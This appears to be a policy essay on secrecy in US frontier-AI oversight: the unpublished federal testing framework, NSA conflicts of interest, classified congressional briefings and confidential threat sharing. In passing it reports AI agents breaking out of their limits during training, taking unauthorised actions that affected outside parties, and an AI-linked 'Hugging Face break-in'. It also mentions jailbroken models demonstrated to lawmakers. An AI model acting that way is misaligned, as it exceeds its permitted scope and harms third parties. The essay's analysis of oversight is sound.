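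Most of the complaint is about accountability, but one of its arguments concerns safety. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published detailed reports on the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after it happened, so other developers could check their own systems for the same problems. Protect Democracy argues that because the federal framework is secret, independent evaluators can't know whether the government tests for this kind of behaviour, or whether the fixes they recommend conflict with what the government wants. This is a fair point, but evaluators might not find out even if the framework were published, since it could mostly cover deadlines and confidentiality and barely mention what testers look for.

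Secret rules also favour companies that have seen them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted it published.

### The case for secrecy

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticised the order but accepted that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Semafor argued that the guidelines are mainly useful for giving the government a head start on what is coming. This could help with offensive hacking as well as defence, and the government would want to keep its knowledge of both private. Even a single result can be sensitive. If testers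 found that a model could reliably break into one brand of water-pump controller, publishing that before the maker had a patch would show attackers which controller to target.

Immature tests may also mislead the public. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, said there was still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it. An official score from such a test could unfairly damage a company, or reassure people about a dangerous model. Semafor compared today's AI to 1920s aeroplanes, which took decades of research and regulation to make safe.

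The comparison with aviation also supports publication, because crash investigators published their findings, which let other manufacturers avoid the same mistakes. Officials can misread the results of an immature test as easily as the public can, and if the results are secret, fewer people can correct them. A test's weakness is a good reason to publish its results slowly and with plenty of caveats, as UK AISI does, but it does little to justify withholding them.

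Testers can also keep the questions secret and release the results. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 questions about procedures with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models often answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, and they did not become more likely to refuse as the risk rose and the benefit fell. Scale keeps the questions secret, but developers and outsiders can still use the finding about refusals.

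Neither defence justifies withholding the unclassified framework. Explaining how to submit a model, who reviews it and how long the review takes would not teach anyone to hack. The administration may have commercial or political reasons for withholding the framework, but it has not publicly given a convincing security reason.

### The NSA as judge and user

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it. It warns in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The NSA also reportedly used Mythos Preview while CISA, whose role is purely defensive, was still waiting for full access, so the NSA benefits from the models it judges.

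This conflict is more likely to affect what happens after the NSA's tests than to weaken the tests themselves. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software during a test, the NSA could have the software's maker patch it or keep it secret for spying. The government already decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but keeping a flaw is risky. In 2017 a stolen NSA exploit called EternalBlue helped the WannaCry ransomware spread to computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. The agency's interests could also affect which organisations get early access to a model. Outsiders would struggle to see either distortion.

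The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the NSA judges. A federal court in California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process by labelling it a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. The government may appeal, and in a parallel case the federal appeals court in Washington had already refused to suspend the label. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has treated Anthropic's models unfairly. But a company that suspected unfair treatment would struggle to prove it, because the threshold is secret and the order gives companies no right to challenge a decision.

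CISA shares responsibility for the benchmark and could in principle act as a counterweight to the NSA, but it is in a weak position to argue. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office. The Brennan Center added that the NSA had also been through a political purge of its leadership in 2025.

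### White House control of the Commerce centre

CAISI does not conduct hacking operations, so it lacks the NSA's conflict of interest, but political officials can easily overrule it. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting the job. Hindustan Times reported that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with the company. If they were right, the centre lost its leader for reasons unrelated to testing.

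Pressure can also come from outside government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March. According to the Brennan Center, he was still reportedly instrumental in delaying the executive order, and dropped his opposition once the maximum review was cut from 90 days to 30. A private investor thus seems to have influenced how long federal testers get with a model, though he may have been right that a longer review would slow innovation too much.

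The centre reports informally to the White House, which could make political pressure easier to apply. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national-security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. Results for American models are unpublished, so if officials altered a finding, the public would probably learn of it only through a leak.

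### Checks on the testers

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate qualified federally funded research and development centres to assess frontier models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These nonprofit institutes, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and since their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers.

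They do depend on the government, though. The Federation's list includes a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses that the NSA sponsors. A second team there might catch a technical error, but would be in an awkward position if it thought the NSA was using the programme for its own purposes. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, research centres of the same kind under the Energy Department, would be more independent of the NSA and also have nuclear expertise. Any second assessment would have to run alongside the first to fit into 30 days.

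The government could publish its criteria and keep the hacking threshold and any intelligence sources in a classified annex, which the existing classification rules encourage. The Federation wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish what an organisation must do to qualify as a trusted partner. The government could also publish yearly figures, as the NRC does: how many models it reviewed, how many crossed the threshold, how many repairs it asked for and how many of those the developers made. Hickok pointed out that the order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

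With only about five frontier developers, readers could often guess from such figures which company had failed. Combining a year's reviews and publishing the figures six months late would make guessing somewhat harder, and developers would have had time to fix most of the flaws by then. The figures would still show whether reviews lead to repairs, which nobody outside the programme can currently tell.

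Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, could check the figures. They have broad access to records, including classified ones, and both the NSA and the Commerce Department have one. The Homeland Security inspector general ran its own tests at the airports. An inspector general could do something similar here by giving federal testers a model with a known hidden ability and seeing whether they find it. This would measure the detection rate, which outsiders can otherwise only guess at.

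However, a president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The Executive Office of the President, which includes Cairncross's office, has no inspector general at all. Testing therefore loses an inspector general's oversight as control over it moves from the Commerce Department to the White House.

Evaluators working inside the companies would be another source of evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these evaluators have continuous access comparable to that of the company's own safety researchers, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. The evaluators would control the text and tell readers whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body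 if other oversight failed. Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement, and Altman has promised similar access at OpenAI.

These evaluators would check the companies, not the government, but they would still make federal secrecy less harmful, because a public report of a serious flaw would lead people to ask whether federal testers had found it too. The Federation of American Scientists is concerned that developers choose and pay the outside firms, as they will with the auditors they promised under the September accord. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to drop one for reporting more than it wanted.

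The government advises companies to be more open than it is. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published joint voluntary guidance on incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advised developers to have independent auditors check their controls and, where appropriate, to share incident details with the public as early as feasible. Federal testers could follow the same advice without revealing the benchmark.

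The Brennan Center wants Congress to create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. This would address both the NSA's conflict of interest and White House control, and Congress could also require repairs, as it did for nuclear plants. An independent regulator could still be pressured. Even the NRC tried to drop its mock attacks and appeared to let the industry influence its secret standard. But Congress could find out that the NRC was doing badly and change the law. The White House could give Congress the same ability to oversee AI testing, without new legislation, by publishing the framework and a yearly count of findings and repairs.

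## Whether classified briefings lead officials to act

In a classified briefing, lawmakers can ask about test results that the government doesn't publish. But a briefing helps only if people with power learn something new from it, become convinced that it matters, and are free to act on it. Another general warning is of little use to a senator who already fears AI hacking. Learning which water systems a certain model can break into would be more useful, but the senator would not be allowed to tell voters or the water companies.

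A closed briefing is less restrictive than a classified one. It keeps out reporters and the public, but attendees can usually talk about it afterwards. Of the four main AI briefings to Congress since 2023, two were classified and two were only closed.

### The senators' briefing of July 2023

On 11 July 2023, about 70 senators attended a classified briefing on AI. It was the second of three AI briefings that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had planned for that summer. According to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*, the briefers included the deputy defense secretary, the director of national intelligence, the head of the agency that analyses satellite images, and the White House science adviser.

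Schumer later held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with executives, academics, unions and civil-rights groups. He and three other senators, two of them Republicans, then wrote a policy roadmap for the Senate's committees, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Schumer had announced the forums in June, so the classified briefing can't have prompted them. The briefing may have helped the senators ask better questions, but no major AI safety law followed.

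Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame closed-door meetings for the failure of bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data. They argue that without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the Senate also held public hearings on AI that year, including one with Sam Altman of OpenAI in May, and they didn't produce a law either.

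### The House briefings of spring 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that the briefings covered the companies' new models, the danger to critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American AI. OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees and the White House the same week.

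In a more vivid demonstration at another session that week, presenters used jailbroken models to show committee members how someone could plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary". Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how much was available off the shelf and said Congress was "light years behind".

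Anthropic returned on 13 May to demonstrate Mythos live to the committee's members. The briefing was closed but not classified, and the committee's Democrats also asked for a classified one, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. Members asked whether federal agencies were using the model and where CISA stood. A committee aide said the demonstration had made giving civilian defenders access seem more urgent.

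Three of the people best placed to follow up missed the demonstration: Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, and Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the two leaders of the cybersecurity subcommittee. Ramirez's office said that staff would tell her about it. Separately, Government Executive reported that the head of the NSA had briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos, but Mark Warner, that committee's vice chairman, gave no details.

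Ogles' subcommittee held a public hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 4 June. He had been planning a hearing without having seen the demonstration, so it probably didn't cause the hearing, though the April session may have contributed. In his opening statement, Ogles promised to watch whether CISA turned early access to models into practical help for infrastructure operators (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

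The public hearing also produced evidence that would have been useful in the closed sessions. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who runs a software security company, testified that developers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had found with Mythos and disclosed. A member who watches Mythos find a flaw learns that the model is powerful, but Cable's figure shows where money would help, and the member can quote it in a budget debate.

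In November the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and the chairman of the House's China committee published a report with 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese AI models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their investigation began in April, the month of the classified staff briefings, and covers some of the same subjects. But the White House had publicly accused China of copying American models that month, so the committee could have become interested without the briefings.

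### The Hinton briefing

On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a closed but unclassified briefing by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Because the event was a briefing and not a hearing, nobody kept a transcript or testified under oath (HuffPost Greece, *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, 2026).

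Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, the Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity deserved serious attention, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution.

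A week later, Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level AI department (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The briefing can't have inspired the bill, because Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced such a bill by 4 September (Irwin 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

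Bipartisan talks on catastrophic risks were also under way before Hinton spoke. *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported on 14 September that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with Democrats on legislation. SBS attributed the renewed interest to the Hugging Face incident, which was public by then. Kennedy did try to pass a bill quickly that would require an "AI kill switch", but a fellow Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it by refusing the unanimous consent it needed.

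Lawmakers mostly didn't need more alarm that month. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, the House had only four working days between returning from recess and leaving to campaign, and both parties were divided over what to do. Democrats' proposals ranged from a ban on superintelligence to mandatory reporting of catastrophic risks. President Trump was calling the warnings a hoax. A briefing could have changed some of those views, but few Republicans attended this one.

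Schumer, by then the minority leader, had asked for a new classified briefing for all senators. He wanted the administration to explain its testing framework, its controls on technology exports to China, and its plans to defend hospitals, water systems and elections from AI-assisted hacking. Democrats were still seeking answers about the framework three weeks later, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

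### TikTok, Iraq and the election warnings

The strongest example of action following a classified briefing is the TikTok vote of March 2024. On 7 March, officials from the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies briefed the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the app. The same day, the committee voted 50 to 0 for a bill to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The full House passed the bill 352 to 65 six days later, and President Biden signed a version of it in April.

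Lawmakers had done much of the work on the TikTok bill before the classified briefing. Members of both parties had introduced it two days earlier, after months of drafting, and policymakers had argued about TikTok for about four years. TikTok also helped its opponents on the day of the briefing by prompting users to phone Congress, which irritated many members.

The classified intelligence on TikTok didn't persuade every member of Congress. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing for the whole House that she had heard nothing unique to TikTok. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, voted against the bill, though he probably knew more of the secret evidence than almost any other member. After the bill became law, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it in 2025.

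In 2002 the intelligence agencies sent Congress a classified estimate of more than 90 pages on Iraqi weapons, about ten days before its October vote on whether to authorise war with Iraq. The Washington Post later reported, citing the people who guarded the document, that no more than six senators read past its five-page summary. The estimate included significant dissent. For example, the State Department's intelligence bureau didn't think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

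The agencies also released a public version, which the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised in 2004 for dropping many phrases such as "we judge" that marked claims as opinions, and for not naming the agencies that disagreed. Bob Graham, the committee's chairman in 2002, had read the full estimate and voted against the war. But the full estimate's main conclusion, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was wrong, so if more members of Congress had read it, they would have been less certain but still misinformed.

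In 2016, when Russian hackers probed state election systems, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security sent states warnings that listed suspicious internet addresses. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that technicians could use the addresses, but that the warnings gave states no reason to take them more seriously than other alerts. The warnings often didn't reach the right people. Many chief election officials learned only in September 2017 that their states had been among the targets.

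The department then began sponsoring security clearances for election officials. By March 2018, only about 20 of the roughly 150 eligible people had full clearance. The government gave others temporary access to a classified briefing that February. The briefing helped them understand the threat, but they couldn't explain it to the county workers who ran the machines.

### What the cases that led to action have in common

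The committee that voted on TikTok had to decide that day on a finished bill aimed at a named company tied to a foreign rival, so a member who was persuaded only had to vote yes. Congress was in a similar position in 2017, when it banned federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company. It could add the ban to the annual defence bill. The heads of six intelligence agencies had testified in public that they wouldn't want Kaspersky's software on their own computers, so members could explain their votes without revealing secrets.

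Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and officials had other reasons to act in each. Still, the AI briefings mostly lacked these features. No vote was pending after the 2023 briefing or the Mythos demonstration. Hinton's audience could choose among several bills, but none was close to passing. The possible culprits in an AI disaster also include unidentified criminals and American companies that many lawmakers want to win the race with China. The House report on Chinese models fits the pattern better because it names a foreign rival.

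These features make action more likely, but not necessarily wise. When Congress considered the Iraq war, it also had an identified enemy, an imminent vote and a text to vote on. If a classified briefing wrongly claimed that an AI model was about to enable a pathogen attack, the same conditions would help Congress pass a bad law quickly. An urgent deadline also leaves members less time to read dissenting views.

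### A warning that reached the right officials

Briefings for the executive branch have an advantage because a minister or agency head can often act without a vote. A recent case involving AI chips shows that this advantage may not be enough.

In spring 2026 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, drafted a classified memo about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman who had been in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer. She had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the possible diversion of American technology to China. CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* reported that the vice president, the treasury and commerce secretaries and the CIA director all received the memo. The FBI had warned congressional leaders months earlier, according to The Tribune's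 *US Commerce Secretary sent classified memo on Nvidia CEOs affair*, which relayed CNN's reporting.

The Commerce Department cleared sales of advanced AI chips in May, Axios reported. Mesa (2026), in *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized*, reports that Trump thought the intelligence might have come up but said "it didn't make much of an impact on me". Accounts of when he first heard it range from late 2025 to well after his trip to China in May.

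Publicity seems to have led to more action in a month than the memo had in about half a year. The New York Times published the story on 29 October. In November the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties pushed to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

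But the officials may have had good reason not to act on the memo. Intelligence officials later told congressional staff that they had no indication that China had assigned the woman to collect information on Huang, or that she had passed on anything of significant value. China denies that she is a spy. The administration had also agreed to the chip sales in principle in December 2025, before Rubio wrote the memo, and none of the approved chips had shipped by May. The FBI had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year, so the blacklisting might have come anyway. The case shows that a classified warning can reach nearly everyone with authority over a policy and leave few visible signs, but it doesn't prove that secrecy prevented a necessary decision.

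### Silence, staff and selected evidence

Members of Congress aren't allowed to repeat classified evidence in a speech, a committee report or a conversation with the company concerned. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate, and Senator Mike Gravel used that protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But a chamber can discipline its members, and an agency that expects a leak will probably tell members less. The intelligence committees can also vote to release secrets, but they very rarely do.

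The TikTok vote shows that lawmakers can pass a bill without disclosing all the evidence. Withholding evidence is more of a problem when they need to persuade others over months, as they do for most AI legislation. A member who wants to make hospitals replace old equipment, for example, can't easily answer their objections about cost by citing classified information.

Members also rely on aides to check claims and turn them into legislation. House members' personal offices have generally been limited to two cleared aides each, who may specialise in defence or foreign affairs and know little about AI. The April briefings partly avoided this problem because they were given directly to committee staff, but they did little to help members of other committees who would later have to vote.

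Whoever gives a briefing also chooses what to include. Anthropic's demonstration could be accurate and still serve its interests, since the company was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and wanted agencies to use its models. The NSA and the Commerce Department's centre aren't fully neutral alternatives, because the NSA uses the models it judges and the centre has informal ties to the White House. Congress therefore has few ways to check what it hears. At the two-hour briefing for congressional staff on the Nvidia case, the agencies didn't provide Rubio's memo, although both intelligence committees had asked for it.

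A simple calculation shows how much the briefer's motives should matter to the listener. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is seriously dangerous. A briefer who wants to cause alarm would give a frightening demonstration with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious and 0.6 if it were minor. After seeing one, the lawmaker should raise the estimate to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39.

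If an independent tester would produce equally frightening evidence with probability 0.9 when the danger is serious but only 0.1 when it is minor, that evidence should raise the estimated probability of serious danger to about 0.79. These numbers are invented, but the difference between them is why an independent source is worth having. The same reasoning applies to a reassuring briefing from an agency that wants to avoid regulation.

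### What a closed room is good for

Supporters of private briefings reply that people are more candid without cameras. An official can admit that a government network is weak, and a member of Congress can ask a basic question without looking foolish. Garbarino told Axios that such meetings help the committee make sure Congress is "asking the right questions". A company can also demonstrate an attack on software that still has no patch, which would be reckless in public.

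The reactions to the jailbroken models suggest that a live demonstration often makes a stronger impression than a written report. But fear doesn't necessarily lead members to act. At a private House Oversight roundtable that spring, lawmakers of both parties described their anxieties about AI, and one asked whether the industry might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI*. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's top Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible protections in place.

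Much of this candour requires privacy but not classification. The people who saw Mythos could discuss the demonstration afterwards in general terms, and the company could still hide the details of any unpatched flaw. Hinton needed even less privacy, since he repeated his warning to reporters the same day. Two weeks later, Kokotajlo (2026) published his public testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, which warned about companies automating their own AI research. Other senators and his critics can quote it and argue with it. Classification is easiest to justify when the briefer has to reveal an intelligence source, an unpatched flaw in a named system or weapons information.

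### Making briefings more useful

Briefers could provide an unclassified summary with every classified briefing, ideally before the members leave the room. The Iraq estimate shows that a summary has to preserve the level of confidence, the dissenting views and who holds them. Briefers could summarize an AI test without naming the flaw involved. They might write that a model broke into well-defended networks in some trials, that two agencies disagreed about how realistic the networks were, and that operators of old industrial equipment should restrict remote access.

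GAO's public report on four chatbots left out the prompts and, in the detailed results, the platforms' names. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, said one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress would examine AI threats to infrastructure, MeriTalk reported. Hassan had requested GAO's work, so the report didn't create her concern. But the members who saw jailbroken models in a closed session in April learned something similar, and colleagues who weren't there can use GAO's report.

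Congress also needs technical staff who don't work for the companies or the president. The Office of Technology Assessment studied subjects such as nuclear weapons and computer security for congressional committees from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority cut its funding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since taken over some of that work. A small team of AI specialists with security clearances, at GAO or in a revived office, could attend briefings and ask how many attempts a model needed, whether an older model could do the same, and what the briefer had left out. Ten specialists at $250,000 a year each would cost $2.5 million a year.

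Such a team would need the test records, and the administration might refuse to hand them over. Defense Daily reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both have federal customers, so the directive could slow their answers to Congress. Congress can attach conditions to agencies' budgets or issue subpoenas, but both take time and require a willing majority.

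The bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which launched in the House in November with more than two dozen members, may help in the meantime. According to Lau and colleagues, it plans to use contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to quickly work out what caused an AI incident and inform Congress. Informal contacts are a poor substitute for independent staff because they too can choose what to share, but members who hear from several of them can compare their accounts.

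Organisers could also schedule briefings around decisions. Before a committee votes on CISA's budget, for example, members could see a model attack a copy of a hospital network, hear what the repairs would cost, and receive a draft amendment to fund them. The committee's leaders and the budget staff should attend. Six months later, the briefers could return to report how many hospitals had made the repairs.

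## Whether threat information shared in confidence gets used

Lawmakers can pay for a repair, but someone at a company usually has to make it, so agencies and companies also share threat information with each other in confidence. An agency might warn an AI developer that foreign spies are trying to recruit its staff, or that criminals are misusing its model. A developer might tell an agency what a new model can do, which flaws it has found in other companies' software, or that one of its AI agents has broken into someone else's system.

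Little of this traffic is public, so the best evidence on whether anyone uses it comes from older programmes in ordinary cybersecurity.

### Four older programmes

In 2011 the Pentagon began a pilot with more than a dozen defence contractors. The NSA supplied classified signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious traffic, such as a web address that malware contacts. Internet providers used the signatures to filter the contractors' traffic, so the contractors never had to handle the secrets. Carnegie Mellon University studied the pilot for the Pentagon and counted 52 detections of malicious activity, only two of which came from NSA data that the companies didn't already have, The Washington Post reported in January 2012.

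With so few detections, the NSA's true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. The count also doesn't measure how serious each detection was, and the NSA's two might have been the most serious. Still, although the pilot solved the delivery problem, most of the information it delivered was already known.

The Department of Homeland Security's Automated Indicator Sharing programme has sent suspicious internet addresses and similar data from computer to computer since 2016. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of participants fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and that the number of indicators fell by about 93%. Much of the drop in indicators occurred because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. An earlier review by the inspector general found that the indicators often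 lacked the context recipients needed to decide what to do.

In the much smaller Enduring Security Framework, which began around 2009, officials from the NSA and other agencies met privately with the heads of large technology and defence companies, and gave some of them temporary clearances for classified briefings. One subject was an attack that could make a computer useless by corrupting its BIOS, the built-in software that starts it. In a 2012 email that Al Jazeera America published in 2014, NSA director Keith Alexander wrote that Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft had completed an effort to secure the BIOS on business computers. NIST had meanwhile published guidelines under which a computer accepts new BIOS code only if it carries a valid digital signature.

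The claim of success comes from the NSA. Independent researchers had publicly demonstrated BIOS attacks by 2009, so the manufacturers might have acted without the briefings. But five companies did make a change that reached a large share of the world's office computers, and nobody can claim a comparable result for the NSA's signatures.

Secrecy probably did the most damage in the case of the Aurora test. In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by attacking it through its controls. They disconnected it from the grid and reconnected it when the two had fallen out of step. Utilities could protect their generators with special relays, but the government marked the details "For Official Use Only", a restriction short of classification. In 2013, several engineers complained in the trade magazine *POWER* that the restriction had kept the information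 from the people who needed it, and that few utilities had installed the protective hardware. A year later, the Department of Homeland Security released more than 800 pages on the test, apparently by mistake, to someone who had asked about an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name.

Restricted handling was only one reason repairs were slow. The industry's 2007 advisory was not binding, and some utility engineers doubted that the attack would work outside a laboratory. More openness might have settled those doubts sooner.

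The BIOS warning was easier to act on than the Aurora one because a handful of recipients controlled the product and could order the repair without passing on the secret. A programmer can write code that checks a signature without knowing which foreign government prompted the work. Protecting generators from Aurora required each utility to work out which of its own machines were exposed, and its engineers needed the details to do that.

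### Warnings to AI developers

Frontier AI is closer to the BIOS case because there are only about five frontier developers and each controls its own models. An official with classified information about a planned theft could brief all of them in an afternoon, if each had cleared staff with the authority to change the company's security.

IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes making this a regular service. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would collect classified intelligence about AI threats, combine it with what CAISI learns from companies and outside evaluators, and send warnings to industry at suitable classification levels. The plan is sensible, but the 2011 pilot is a reason to check early whether companies learn anything new from the warnings.

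The agencies' published warnings are not very encouraging on that point. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned in an advisory that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all raised the issue publicly or with Congress in February, so the advisory can't have surprised them. It may have been more useful to smaller developers, or as official backing for measures that inconvenience customers. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026) described that warning as light on details and mostly a repeat of basic advice, such as patching quickly.

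Agencies have to leave a lot out of public advisories, so their private warnings may be far better. A classified warning that stopped a theft would leave hardly any public trace. The most useful message on record from an agency to a developer is CAISI's report to OpenAI about ChatGPT Agent. It was apparently unclassified, and it went to people who could fix the product.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

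Developers have more to tell the government than they used to, because their models now find software flaws faster than anyone can fix them. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary until 2 July 2026 to form a clearinghouse for these flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is supposed to confirm flaws, distribute patches, and "deconflict" scanning so that two teams don't search the same program and send its maintainers the same reports.

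The maintainers who asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly would presumably welcome having them ranked. Joyce warned the House that a security team with an unranked list of thousands of flaws faces immediate "patch fatigue", and noted that a flaw is less urgent if attackers can't reach it from outside the network. Ranking the reports may therefore be the most valuable thing the clearinghouse could do.

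It could also work out something that no single company can. Suppose one developer's model finds 200 flaws in a program, another's finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is

200 × 150 / 60 = 500.

Together they have found 290 flaws, so about 210 remain. In practice, similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate would still help maintainers decide whether to keep patching a program or replace it.

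It is unclear whether the clearinghouse works yet, because there is no public count of the flaws it has confirmed or the patches it has distributed. A reasonable first test would be whether maintainers fix a larger share of serious flaws within 90 days of a report than they did before the clearinghouse. By late May, volunteers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If the share stays low, the clearinghouse will mainly have produced a list of unpatched flaws that spies would want to steal. The NSA's role as a consultant to the Treasury also raises the old question of whether the agency would rather use some of those flaws than see them fixed.

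### Sharing among companies

Companies can warn each other without the government. At a December 2025 hearing, Logan Graham of Anthropic asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" to the government and also wanted companies to alert one another, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025). A channel between companies already existed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have all signed its voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers biological, chemical and nuclear risks as well as hacking.

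Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, testified alongside Joyce two days after Trump signed the executive order. He urged policymakers to build on existing channels, because trusted relationships work faster than new institutions, and to prefer a few meaningful signals to a large volume of data. The history of Automated Indicator Sharing supports his preference for fewer signals. The forum he runs is one of the existing channels, but he did not list xAI among its members, and foreign developers of open models have no obvious reason to join.

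The forum's agreement doesn't seem to have made much difference in the summer of 2026, though it may have helped in ways nobody has disclosed. Amazon and Anthropic were parties to it when Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, and the finding still led to an export-control order. Several members also had similar containment failures within a few months of each other. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half affected an outside party. The article, written by a co-founder of a security company, puts the real number above 80.

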